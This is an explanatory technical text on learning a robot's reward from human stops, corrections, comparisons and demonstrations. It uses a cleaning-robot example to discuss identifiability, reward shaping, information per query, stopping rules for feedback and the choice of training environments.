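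An owner deciding whether to stop a robot compares the rest of its current plan with halting. If the owner prefers that the robot finish, they don't press the button, even if other plans would be much better. For the owner above, the wall route scores 6, the detour behind the chair scores 2, and halting on the bare floor at the outset scores 0. Another owner likes having the carpet swept and gives each carpet step +1, so the detour scores 10 and the wall route 6. The two owners rank the routes in opposite orders, but if standing still earns nothing, neither would stop the robot at any point on either route. Their shutdown signals therefore can't distinguish them, however many times the robot runs these two routes.

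A learner could tell the two owners apart using other runs, because each owner's carpet weight is the same everywhere. If the robot planned to circle on the carpet without ever docking, the first owner would stop it and the second would not. From that response, the learner could work out which of the two good routes the owner prefers. This requires a robot that still makes bad plans, and a robot makes fewer of them as it improves.

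A learner that uses only the stops will miss much about the owner's reward, even with an unlimited supply of bad plans. If no weight in a reward is positive and standing still earns zero, the rest of every plan scores zero or less. Such a reward satisfies every possible stop constraint, so stops alone can't rule out an owner who wants the robot never to move. Runs that the owner watched and allowed to finish can, since an uninterrupted wall route gives $w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$. Baur and colleagues, using their own model of when people stop a robot, saw a similar weakness in a simulated grid. Stops strongly constrained the low-reward areas but gave relatively little guidance beyond what to avoid.

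Stops provide information that corrections between docking routes cannot. A halted robot never docks, so the stop in the previous section gave evidence about how the value of docking compares with the penalty for approaching the person. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either one alone if each settles something that the other leaves open.

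### Testing the claim that comparisons teach more

Larian and colleagues argue that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible region than corrections or stops do. They reason that someone who can compare any two trajectories can make the comparison behind any correction or stop, and many others, so comparisons produce every constraint that corrections or stops produce. With only a few queries, the order changes and demonstrations do best.

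The idea is sound, but the regions as printed don't support it. The stop region requires

$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_{\text{halted at } t}) - \Phi(\xi)\big) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every trajectory } \xi \text{ and every time } t$$

This describes an owner who would rather halt every run at every moment. But the real owner prefers finishing the wall route, which scores 6, to halting at its start, which scores 0, so the true weights lie outside the printed stop region. The true weights always lie inside the comparison region, because true comparisons agree with them. The comparison region therefore can't be contained in the stop region, contrary to the proposition.

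The printed correction region has a similar fault. It requires the corrected trajectory to score at least as high as the rollout for every pair with the same start, with no condition on which of the two is better. Each pair therefore counts in both directions, and only weights that score all routes from a given start equally satisfy both. The owner's weights, which score the wall route 11 points above the direct route, would again fall outside the region.

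Both regions need a condition that the human intervenes only when the intervention is an improvement. With $w^\star$ for the true weights, the repaired versions are

$$H_{\text{corr}} = \{\, w : w \cdot (\Phi(\xi') - \Phi(\xi)) \geq 0 \ \text{ whenever } \xi, \xi' \text{ share a start and } w^\star \cdot (\Phi(\xi') - \Phi(\xi)) > 0 \,\}$$

$$H_{\text{stop}} = \{\, w : w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_{\text{halted at } t}) - \Phi(\xi)) \geq 0 \ \text{ whenever } w^\star \cdot (\Phi(\xi_{\text{halted at } t}) - \Phi(\xi)) > 0 \,\}$$

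Larian and colleagues use nearly the same condition in a later proof in their appendix, so the repair is probably what they meant. With the repair, the comparison region is part of the correction region. It is also part of the stop region, provided that a halted run is among the trajectories a person may compare. If the interface shows only pairs of finished routes that end at the dock, a stop can give information about the goal that no comparison in that interface can.

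The word "strictly" needs further justification, because adding constraints can't enlarge a region but may leave it unchanged. For example, if the robot always starts from the same spot, all comparisons between its complete runs share a start, so it learns exactly as much from unlimited corrections as from unlimited comparisons. Similarly, if carpet is the only feature and standing still earns nothing, a single stop before a stretch of carpet shows that carpet's weight isn't positive, and no comparison can add to that.

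Larian and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that, for each kind of feedback, some true comparison removes a part with positive volume from the feasible region which that feedback leaves. Removing that part makes the region smaller, which is what the proposition concludes. With finitely many trajectories, the assumption and the conclusion are equivalent once the containment holds. The trajectory-local lemma can't fill the gap, because it limits what can be learned from stops on one run, while the proposition concerns stops on all runs together. After repair, the propositions establish that unlimited comparisons are never less informative than the other feedback, but how much more informative they are depends on the environment.

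### Why much of the leftover ambiguity is harmless

A larger feasible region is a problem only if some of the rewards in it would make the robot behave worse. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so each action in each state always has the same result, and the learner has found weights that reproduce a complete and correct set of orderings between routes that share a start. Under those weights, the owner's favourite route from the bedroom scores higher than every worse route from the bedroom. A fixed policy in a deterministic environment follows a single route from each start, so a robot that picks the best route under the learned weights picks one that the owner likes best. Its regret from every start is therefore zero.

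Ties are an exception because the constraints allow equality. Weights of zero satisfy every constraint, but a robot with those weights would score every route the same. The learner therefore has to require that preferred routes score strictly higher, at least where the owner isn't indifferent.

Comparing runs from different starting states would also show, for example, that the owner values a run from the bedroom more than one from the kitchen. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so knowing this doesn't change what it should do next.

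An experiment by Larian and colleagues fits this argument. They generated 50 small grids with lava and deterministic moves, and excluded ten from the teaching. An algorithm picked a small number of the other grids and chose feedback within them to cover as many constraints as possible. They then measured the simulated robot's regret in all 50 grids. Mean regret was 0.000 for corrections, comparisons and demonstrations, and 0.188 for stops. The feedback was finite and came from an error-free simulated teacher, so the results don't directly test the unlimited case. They do show that corrections can be good enough for choosing a route even though comparisons constrain the reward more tightly, and that the same isn't true of stops. The argument from same-start orderings doesn't apply to stops, because a stop only ranks a plan against its own halted version and doesn't rank the good plans against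 each other.

### Reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers had studied this kind of harmless ambiguity for a different purpose. Designers often add hints to a reward to speed up training, and they want hints that don't change which policy is best. In *potential-based reward shaping*, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $u(s)$, its *potential*, and pays the robot for moving to states with higher potential:

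$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,u(s') - u(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. Along a route, each state in between appears twice, once when the robot enters it and once when the robot leaves, and the two terms cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, only the two ends are left:

$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) + \gamma^T u(s_T) - u(s_0)$$

where $G$ is the route's total reward before shaping, $G'$ is the total after it, and $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states. The term for the last state vanishes if finished runs end in a state with zero potential, or if the run goes on forever with discounting and the potentials are bounded. Every route from $s_0$ then shifts by the same amount, $-u(s_0)$, and their order stays the same.

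If the cleaning robot's potential is −2 for each tile of distance from the dock and there is no discounting, the robot gains 2 for every tile it moves nearer and loses 2 for every tile it moves away. From a start six tiles away, every route that reaches the dock gives a total of exactly 12 in hint rewards, however much the robot wanders. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still give a positive reward, but that no policy can raise its total by looping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the basic result in 1999. They also proved a partial converse, that any change to the reward that preserves the best policies under all dynamics must take this form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

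Corrections between docking routes can't reveal whether the owner's reward includes this bonus for progress, since both routes in any pair receive the same total bonus of 12. The same is true of a penalty for each tile of the antique rug if every available route crosses the four tiles once, because the penalty is then equivalent to a potential that depends on how many of those tiles are left to cross.

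Skalse and colleagues work out how much of this ambiguity remains with different kinds of data, and call a reward *partially identifiable* if even infinite data leaves several candidates. One of their theorems covers people who compare complete trajectories and make errors that follow the exponential choice rule from the previous section. Infinitely many such comparisons determine the reward except for rewards on transitions the robot can never reach and shaping whose potential is the same at every starting state. Corrections don't compare trajectories from different starting states, so they also leave undetermined any shaping whose potential differs between those states, which affects only how good one starting state is relative to another.

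Larian and colleagues' linear rewards, however, use the same carpet and person weights in every room, so comparing a bedroom run with a kitchen run might also narrow down their relative size. That wouldn't change the best route from any start for which the learner already has complete orderings, but it could matter in a new house.

The effect of shaping on stops again depends on what the engineer assumes about standing still. If the halted robot keeps collecting discounted rewards forever, the halted run is a complete trajectory from the same start, and shaping shifts its return by the same amount as the full run's. If standing still earns nothing, the learner is comparing a fragment with a complete run, and the potential at the place of the halt doesn't cancel. A stop would then seem to carry information about the potential, but only because the engineer assumed that standing still earns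 nothing.

Demonstrations have the same limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result for a fixed distribution of starting states and fixed dynamics. In that version, expert behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for behaviour that has zero probability under the expert's policy.

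Not every unknown number attached to a state is harmless. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes a learner that recovers exactly which action an expert prefers in each state, but not how good the state is. Its scores differ from the true values by an unknown offset for each state. If someone uses those scores as rewards, the offsets act as bonuses for visiting some states and penalties for visiting others. These offsets are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if they have the shaping form, which they generally don't.

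### When the ambiguity matters again

The argument from complete orderings fails once actions have uncertain results. Suppose the robot can do only four things from its start, and compare the original owner with one who hardly minds carpet and gives each carpet step −0.1:

| Outcome | Original owner | Owner who hardly minds carpet |
|---|---|---|
| Route along the wall | 6 | 6 |
| Detour behind the chair | 2 | 5.6 |
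| Halt at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | −5 | −2.3 |

Both owners rank the four outcomes in the same order, so they would give identical corrections and comparisons among them if they made no errors. Now suppose a door on the wall route is shut on one run in five, and the robot then ends up taking the direct route. Trying the wall route is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.8 to the original owner, which is more than the detour is worth, but 4.34 to the other owner, which is less than the detour is worth. The best policy now depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes, which can't be inferred from the ranking. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are sufficient for computing a best policy in a fixed environment, but that error-free comparisons are not sufficient when outcomes are uncertain.

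The learner can tell these two owners apart by asking whether the owner prefers an 80 per cent chance of the wall route to a certain detour. Skalse and colleagues prove that a full set of preferences over such gambles determines the reward up to scale, except for unreachable transitions and shaping that is equal at all starts. Human error can also reveal the difference. At $\beta = 1$, the original owner would pick the wall route over the detour 98 per cent of the time and the other owner only 60 per cent. This works only if people err as the exponential rule describes and the learner sees the same choice many times. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error would not carry this information.

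The guarantee of zero regret assumes that the robot finds the best policy, but training often doesn't find it. The robot may then have to choose between a policy that does well from the bedroom but poorly from the kitchen and one that does the reverse. That choice requires knowing how much is at stake from each start, which same-start orderings don't reveal. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the set of best ones.

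How much these limits matter also depends on what the learned reward is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner used for imitation needn't recover what the person wants as long as the imitation works. Someone who reads the learned weights to find out what the owner cares about does need that information. A weight of zero for the antique rug could mean that the owner doesn't mind the robot crossing it, or that no correction gave any information about it.

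Even true shaping can become harmful when the dynamics change. Suppose a learner stores its reward as a table with one entry for each state and action, and the entries include the bonus of 2 for moving one tile nearer the dock. Someone then fits a raised door sill, and the robot's wheels spin without moving it when it tries to cross. The table still gives the bonus of 2 for each attempt, because its entries reflect the old dynamics as well as what the owner wants. Over a long enough run, the robot gets more reward from spinning at the sill than from docking. Recomputing the bonus from the robot's actual movement would give zero for each failed attempt.

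The problem gets worse if rewards can depend on the state that an action leads to. In the old house, the robot always moved when it drove forward at the doorway, so the feedback gave no information about the reward for driving forward and staying in place. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a wide class of data sources, the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the dynamics have changed. Their result doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action, like those of Larian and colleagues.

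Those rewards have their own weakness, which is that they can fail when the robot's options change. Larian and colleagues prove a general theorem about this. In the old house, the robot had to cross the antique rug, so learning the wrong penalty for crossing it did no harm. If the owner opens a second door from the bedroom, the robot can choose for the first time whether to cross the rug, but its old corrections contain no information about which the owner would prefer.

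## Why repeated queries add little, and when to stop asking

Some weights can't be learned from stops and corrections, however many a person gives. For the weights that can, the first few signals usually provide most of the information, and information theory can measure how quickly the value of each additional signal falls. Information is measured in *bits*. A learner gains one bit when it rules out half of a set of equally likely candidates, and two bits when it rules out three-quarters. If every point in the feasible region is equally likely, a constraint that halves the region is worth one bit.

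### How many bits a stop can carry

Jeon and colleagues use this measure to decide which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Before a query, the learner can predict how likely each response $c$ is, and the information it expects to gain about the reward $r$ is

$$I(r; c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}\right] = H(c) - H(c \mid r)$$

where $P(c)$ averages $P(c \mid r)$ over the learner's current beliefs. The *entropy* $H(c)$ measures how unpredictable the response is to the learner, and $H(c \mid r)$ measures how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the reward. Since $H(c \mid r)$ can't be negative, no query is worth more on average than the entropy of its own answer. If the owner stops a run with probability $p$, that entropy is

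$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the owner stops half of all runs, each run can yield one bit of information, but if the owner stops only 1 per cent of them, each run yields at most 0.08 bits on average.

A rare stop is informative when it happens, though. Suppose 100 reward functions are equally likely, and only one of them would lead the owner to stop this run. If the owner stops it, the learner identifies the reward function and gains $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. Otherwise, it rules out one candidate and gains 0.014 bits. The expected gain is the same 0.08 bits.

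These figures are upper limits on how much the learner can learn about the reward. If the owner stops one run in a hundred because the phone rings, each stop is just as surprising, but the learner gains nothing because knowing the reward wouldn't have helped predict the stop.

Recording the step at which the owner stopped the system raises the maximum information a response can provide, because the response then has more possible values. The last column below assumes five possible stopping steps, all equally likely once the owner decides to stop.

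| Chance of a stop | Most that "stopped or not" can yield, on average | Surprise of one stop | Most that the stopping step can yield, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.0 bits | 2.16 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.70 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 0.10 bits |

The timing of a stop adds little when stops are rare, since a run that finishes has no stopping time. It can add much more when the owner would almost certainly stop the run. One example uses the stopping-time model of Ghosal and colleagues at $\beta = 1$, with a learner that can't tell whether the owner dislikes the robot crossing the carpet or is indifferent to it. Both possible owners object to the robot approaching the person, so they stop it on the direct route 99 and 96 per cent of the time, and whether a stop occurs gives the learner only 0.007 bits. The step at which it occurs gives 0.10 bits,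 about fifteen times as much, because the owner who dislikes carpet crossings stops the robot after its first step two-thirds of the time, while the indifferent one is equally likely to stop it after the first, second or third. Like the model, the calculation assumes that the owner saw the plan beforehand.

Wang found signs of the same effect in real corrections. A learner that used both the timing and the content of corrections did well at inferring the person's goal and predicting corrections, including for people whose data it hadn't trained on.

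### New constraints that repeat old ones

The most common reason for diminishing returns is that the learner could already have predicted the answer. Suppose the robot plans a route over bare floor that takes two steps near the person and ends at the dock. The owner, whose weights are still −4 for a step near the person and 6 for docking, stops it at the outset. If standing still earns nothing, the learner infers

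$$2\,w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \leq 0$$

The next day the robot plans a route with three such steps, and the owner stops that too. If the learner already knows that docking is good, the second stop adds nothing. The first stop showed that two steps near the person outweigh docking, so each step must be bad, and three must outweigh docking as well. If the learner didn't know that docking was good, the second stop could still rule out some possibilities, such as an owner with a person weight of +2 and a goal weight of −5.

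If the owner then watches a route with only one step near the person and lets it finish, we learn that $w_{\text{person}} + w_{\text{goal}} \geq 0$. The reward for docking is therefore between one and two times the penalty for a step near the person. The true ratio is 1.5.

The difference is in how much each response shrinks the feasible region for these two weights. Knowing that docking is good limits the weights to half a disc. The stop on the two-step route cuts the region to 35 per cent of the half-disc, a gain of 1.5 bits. The stop on the three-step route leaves it at 35 per cent, so it adds no information. Letting the one-step route finish cuts the region to 10 per cent of the half-disc, a further 1.8 bits.

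After that, more routes of this kind can't shrink the region, because the learner can already predict that a perfectly reliable owner will allow every bare-floor route to the dock with at most one step near the person and stop every route with two or more. Docking could still be worth 1.1 steps near the person or 1.9. Narrowing that down requires a different kind of run, such as one that docks twice and takes three steps near the person.

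An engineer can check for this kind of repetition without asking anyone. For each candidate query, a small optimisation finds the lowest and highest differences in reward between the two options across the feasible region. If both have the same sign, the feasible region already determines the answer.

The number of constraints in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence it contains. Wang's "steadily worse" timing rule can compare every earlier moment with every later one, so a single intervention after 100 steps would give 4,950 comparisons. All of them depend on the same button press and the same assumption about why the person pressed it. Wang trains on a random subset because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the run's length.

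### Repeats that only average out noise

If people make mistakes, asking the same question again can help. Suppose the learner thinks two routes are equally likely to be the better one, and the owner picks correctly 80 per cent of the time. The first answer yields 0.28 bits, the second 0.18 and the third 0.13. Five answers yield 0.76 bits in total. The total can't exceed one bit, however many times the learner asks, because the question has only two possible answers and the learner started with even odds.

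An error-free teacher would have supplied the whole bit in the first answer. Noise spreads the same information over more queries, so uncertainty can keep falling for a long time while the learner finds out only one thing. The exception is when the error rate also reveals how far apart the options are, as with the two owners who ranked the routes alike.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. An owner who can't see the edge of the carpet from the sofa will misjudge the same route the same way every time. After three identical wrong answers, a learner that assumes independent errors will be 98 per cent confident in the wrong conclusion. Asking from a different viewpoint, or asking someone else, would help more than asking a fourth time.

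### Fewer stops from a better system

Feedback can also become less informative because the robot's behaviour has changed. Suppose the owner stops half of the robot's early runs but, after some training, only one run in a hundred. The most the learner can gain from whether a stop occurs falls from 1 bit a run to 0.08, so it would take at least twelve later runs to match one early run.

This fall can happen even if the learner has resolved none of its uncertainty about the reward. If the robot has switched to the route along the wall, it no longer goes near the chair, so the owner has no reason to object. The learner may still not know whether a step near the person is slightly annoying or intolerable, and that uncertainty may matter again as soon as someone moves the furniture.

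### Remaining volume against the number of queries

Larian and colleagues measured diminishing returns by plotting the volume of the feasible region against the number of queries. They used one small gridworld with two kinds of cell, so there were only two weights to learn. For each of eight numbers of queries from 1 to 20, they drew 100 random sets of each kind of feedback from a simulated, error-free teacher. For each set, they calculated the share of a dense grid of points on the unit disc that satisfied all the constraints.

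| Feedback | Rank at every budget from 1 to 20 (1 = smallest region) | Rank with unlimited feedback | How the volume changed with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 | 3 | Already a thin sliver after one query |
| Comparisons | 2 | 1 | Shrank steadily, and came close to demonstrations from about 15 |
| Corrections | 3 | 2 | Shrank slowly, then levelled off |
| Stops | 4 | 4 | Shrank slowly, then levelled off at the largest volume |

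Demonstrations start far ahead because each one counts as a single query but provides many constraints. At every state the demonstration visits, the learner can compare the chosen action with all the others. A comparison, a correction or a stop provides only one constraint, which can remove at most half of the disc. With unlimited feedback, comparisons overtake demonstrations because they eventually rank all routes, including the poor ones that demonstrations never rank against each other. According to the discussion of the heatmaps, this happens as the budget grows, but the volume curves don't show it by 20 queries.

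Some of the slowdown follows from geometry. With two weights, the feasible region is a wedge, and only the tightest constraint on each side affects its width. If the queries are independent random draws and no two constraints coincide, the constraint from the $B$th query is equally likely to rank anywhere among the first $B$, so it narrows the wedge with probability $2/B$. The twentieth query has a one in ten chance of narrowing the wedge, and the chance is lower in a small grid where many queries produce the same constraint.

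The height at which a curve levels off depends on how varied the constraints are. The angle of the wedge is 180° minus the angle between the two most extreme difference vectors, so feedback that keeps producing similar vectors leaves a wide wedge. Larian and colleagues attribute the plateaus partly to this repetition and partly to the shared starting state of corrections and the trajectory-local lemma for stops. Repetition is the better explanation because the lemma excludes almost nothing in this grid. It also fits their observation that corrections and stops levelled off well above the volumes they would reach with unlimited feedback, since random sampling rarely found the feedback that would have added more information.

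The ranking does not hold in every setting. It came from random queries, whereas a person usually corrects or stops a robot for a reason. When the same researchers drew feedback at random in their lava grids, learners trained on stops had less regret than learners trained on comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered lava, which carried by far the largest penalty. Two randomly chosen trajectories, however, rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

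The teacher also made no mistakes, so repeating a query added no information. With a real person, repetition would have continued to reduce noise, and every curve would have fallen more slowly. Having only two weights also makes the problem unusually easy, because two well-placed constraints can narrow the wedge from both sides. With ten weights, it takes at least ten constraints to narrow the region in every direction. Finally, a budget that counts a full demonstration and a button press as one query each doesn't reflect how much effort each takes.

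When one kind of feedback stops adding information, another kind may still add some. Jeon and colleagues simulated a learner that chose ten queries in three-feature grids, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. Demonstrations provided a lot of information at first and then levelled off, while comparisons provided it more slowly but eventually narrowed the reward further. A learner that could use both ended with a smaller feasible region and less regret than one limited to demonstrations, and got there in fewer queries than one limited to comparisons. This suggests that when further stops add little information about what the cleaning robot's owner wants, the engineer should try asking for comparisons before concluding that the owner has nothing more to teach.

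### Rules for deciding that the feedback is enough

A simple rule is to stop asking when the learned policy stops changing. It is easy to apply, but if the owner keeps stopping the robot at the same carpet, the repeats will count as confirmation.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule based on regret instead. Raw regret is hard to interpret because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten, so they divide it by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

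$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{V^*_R - V^{\pi}_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward under reward function $R$ for the best policy, the robot's policy $\pi$ or a random policy. The measure is 0 when the robot does as well as possible and 1 when it does no better than chance.

The robot has no access to the true reward, so it has to estimate its regret. It samples many reward functions from its current probability distribution over rewards, computes the regret its policy would have under each, and takes a high quantile of the results, such as the level that 95 per cent of them fall below. This quantile is the *value at risk*, a measure borrowed from finance. If the value at risk is below a threshold the user has chosen, such as 0.3, the robot reports that it has had enough feedback.

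A quantile estimated from a finite sample can be too low, so the method adds a safety margin. With 100 sampled reward functions, the natural estimate of the 95th percentile of regret is the 95th-smallest value. To be 95 per cent sure that its estimate is not below the true percentile, the robot has to use the 99th-smallest.

This rule can stop sooner than one based on the volume of the feasible region. After the stop and the silence in the earlier example, the learner doesn't know the exact value of docking relative to a step near the person. But if every bare-floor route to the dock includes a whole number of such steps and the robot docks once per run, the learner already knows which routes are worth taking. Its regret is zero under every remaining candidate, so more questions about the ratio would waste the owner's time. In a house where the robot might dock twice on one run, the same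 uncertainty could produce regret, and the robot would keep asking under this rule. The bound therefore covers only the situations the engineer includes in the calculation.

Trinh and colleagues tested the regret rule on demonstrations in four simulated domains. They scored it with F1, which combines how often the robot was right when it declared the feedback sufficient with how often it recognized sufficient feedback, and has a maximum of 1. In the two domains with discrete states, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold. Stopping once the policy settled took slightly fewer demonstrations there but was much less accurate. Stopping once the policy matched every demonstration in a set reserved for testing was about as accurate as the regret rule but took more demonstrations.

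The regret rule's accuracy stayed above 95 per cent until around 30 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, although its rate of false declarations of sufficiency passed 5 per cent once around 20 per cent were. Eleven people then tried all three rules in two of the domains. Under the regret rule, they gave demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states in one domain and 25 per cent in the other, compared with 45 to 69 per cent under the alternatives, and their ratings of the final policies didn't differ significantly. The rule needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than in simulation at the same threshold. The researchers suggest that people chose more informative demonstrations than the random ones in the simulation, which is another reason to expect curves from random queries to overstate saturation.

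A system that already has a safe policy can use the same method but stop asking once it is confident that the new policy beats the old one by a chosen margin. This stopping rule may suit a deployed robot better, since its operator has to decide whether to replace a working policy.

These results don't carry over to stops. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues applied the regret rule to four kinds of feedback in a five-by-five grid and averaged the results over 20 simulated runs. The bound on regret fell almost to zero after four demonstrations. Corrections reduced it faster than comparisons did. With stops, the bound fluctuated and hadn't converged after 40.

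They also compared the rule with two others. One waits for the policy to settle, as before. The other tracks the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the reward and stops asking when it has fallen far enough. The F1 scores were:

| Rule | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Low entropy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
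| Settled policy | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Larian, Belsare and colleagues conclude that the regret rule is the more reliable choice. It beat the entropy rule for every kind of feedback, but only its score for demonstrations is good enough to rely on. The entropy rule needs an estimate that can be very unstable with few samples. The scores are averages over many thresholds, including regret thresholds as high as 1.5, which would accept a policy worse than random. The table is therefore weak evidence about how well any of these rules would work with one carefully chosen threshold.

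For stops, the settled-policy rule scored slightly higher than the regret rule. The researchers' explanation is that stops changed the learner's beliefs so little that the settled-policy rule counted the lack of change as success, even when the policy was poor.

A wrong grounding can produce a low bound on regret, just as it can produce a small feasible region, because the remaining candidates may all agree on a policy that the owner would hate.

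### Learned, or no longer tested

Suppose the cleaning robot has taken the wall route 200 times without being stopped. The owner may be satisfied because the robot has learned to keep away from people, or the robot may never have had to choose whether to approach one. An engineer can distinguish these cases by computing how probable the log is under two candidate rewards that differ on whether the robot should keep away from people.

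An owner with the usual weights and one who doesn't mind being approached would both score the wall route 6, because it crosses no carpet and passes nobody. At $\beta = 1$, each would stop it with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. The 200 quiet runs are therefore equally probable under both rewards and don't change the learner's belief about the person weight. They are evidence that docking is good, but the learner had most of that evidence early on.

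The engineer can extend the check to every weight by comparing its range in the current feasible region with its range before any feedback. If the range for the glass vase's weight hasn't changed, nothing in the log has tested it, however long the log is. With a Bayesian learner, the engineer instead compares the spread of beliefs about each weight before and after training.

Testing the robot on held-back feedback is less useful here. If the log contains only wall routes, the held-back part will too, and the robot will predict the owner's silence perfectly. A useful test needs a situation where the remaining candidates predict different responses.

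The app could test this safely by showing the owner the direct route as a plan, before the robot moves, and asking whether to stop it. The owner with the usual weights would say yes 99 per cent of the time, and the one who doesn't mind being approached would say yes 5 per cent of the time. If the learner considers the two equally likely, that one question gives it an average of 0.83 bits of information about which owner it has, while the 200 quiet runs gave it none.

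## Choosing the situations in which to ask

Showing the owner a route that the robot no longer takes works only if the remaining candidates disagree about at least one route in the house. Sometimes they agree on every route, and then the question has to be about a different house.

The antique rug is such a case. Every route from the bedroom to the dock crosses its four tiles. Suppose every run, including any the owner stops, either reaches the dock or ends in the bedroom. Two possible owners both give −1 for a carpet step and −4 for a step near a person. One gives 6 for docking and ignores the rug, while the other gives 10 for docking and −1 for each rug tile crossed. The extra 4 points for docking exactly offset the penalty for the four tiles, so both owners give every run the same score. Their demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops would match, and so would the frequency of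 their mistakes under the exponential choice rule.

Then the owner opens a second door from the bedroom. The new route avoids the rug but crosses three carpet tiles. An owner who ignores the rug scores the hall route 6 and the new route 3, while an owner who protects it scores them 6 and 7. Comparing the two routes now distinguishes these owners, which no amount of feedback in the old house could do.

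### What one environment hides

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, two environments share the same features and the same true weights $w^\star$, and $\mathcal{V}_k$ is the span of all feature differences between trajectories possible in environment $k$. If $\mathcal{V}_2$ contains a direction outside $\mathcal{V}_1$, then some weights fit all the feedback the first environment could produce but contradict a true ordering in the second.

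The proof constructs such weights. Take a feature difference $z$ from the second environment that lies outside $\mathcal{V}_1$, and subtract the part of it that lies inside. The remainder, $u$, is at right angles to every feature difference in the first environment, so for any $\varepsilon$

$$(w^\star + \varepsilon u) \cdot \Delta\Phi = w^\star \cdot \Delta\Phi \quad \text{for every } \Delta\Phi \in \mathcal{V}_1$$

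Adding $u$ to the weights therefore changes no comparison in the first environment. In the second, at least one true ordering $\Delta\Phi'$ does depend on $u$. Choose the sign of $u$ so that $u \cdot \Delta\Phi'$ is negative, and the ordering reverses as soon as

$$\varepsilon > \frac{w^\star \cdot \Delta\Phi'}{|u \cdot \Delta\Phi'|}$$

With the features in the order carpet, person, dock and rug, the hidden direction in the old house is $u = (0,0,4,-1)$. The hall route minus the new route is $(-3,0,0,4)$. If the true owner ignores the rug, this difference is worth 3 to them. Its dot product with $u$ is −4, so the ordering reverses once $\varepsilon$ passes 0.75. The owner who protects the rug corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$.

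The theorem guarantees that the order of two routes is reversed, but this may not worsen the robot's behaviour, since it might never take either route. In this example the reversal involves the best route, so a robot that wrongly concluded that the owner protects the rug would lose 3 points on every run through the new door.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already described the same blind spot. If some vector $v$ gives the same total for every behaviour available in an environment, feedback there may never reveal the weights along $v$. They measure how close an environment comes to this by its *spread*, the smallest singular value of the table of feature totals after subtracting the average behaviour. The spread is roughly how much the available behaviours vary in the direction in which they vary least, and it is zero for the old house. An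 engineer can calculate it before asking for any feedback, because it depends on the features and the layout but not on the reward.

### How much the layout matters

Larian and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two small gridworlds that share the same reward and the same two features, white and grey cells, but place the cells and the exit differently. The weights that fit all the best behaviour in one grid are a strict subset of those that do so in the other. A learner taught only in the more restrictive grid would recover a reward that works in both, while one taught only in the other grid might fail in the more restrictive one. A well-chosen first environment can therefore make a second one unnecessary.

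The researchers then sampled 200 layouts of two by three cells, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five. Some layouts narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region. The researchers attribute the larger regions to the best routes in these layouts being harder to tell apart by their features.

These regions were computed from demonstrations alone, whereas the theorem covers every kind of feedback. Most of the variation probably also has a different cause from the one in the theorem. With two features, cutting the disc to a wedge narrower than half takes constraints in at least two directions, which already span the plane. Layouts that do this therefore differ only in the angles of their constraints.

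A new environment can therefore help even where the theorem doesn't apply. In the earlier bare-floor example, a house with two docks could narrow down the value of docking.

### Picking environments, then feedback

To choose environments and feedback together, Larian and colleagues propose *hierarchical set cover optimal teaching*. It works in three steps:

1. For each training environment, list the feedback the teacher could give there and the constraints it would produce. Pool the lists and drop duplicates.
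2. Pick the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments offer all of them.
3. Start the tally again. From the feedback available in the chosen environments, pick the item that covers the most uncovered constraints, and repeat until none is left.

Suppose the old house offers constraints A, B and C, the house with the second door offers B, C, D and E, and an office offers A and E. The algorithm first picks the house with the second door, which covers four of the five constraints, and then picks either of the others to get A. Within those two environments, it might start with a demonstration that supplies B, C and D and finish with corrections for A and E. Finding the smallest collection is hard in general, so both stages take the best next item.

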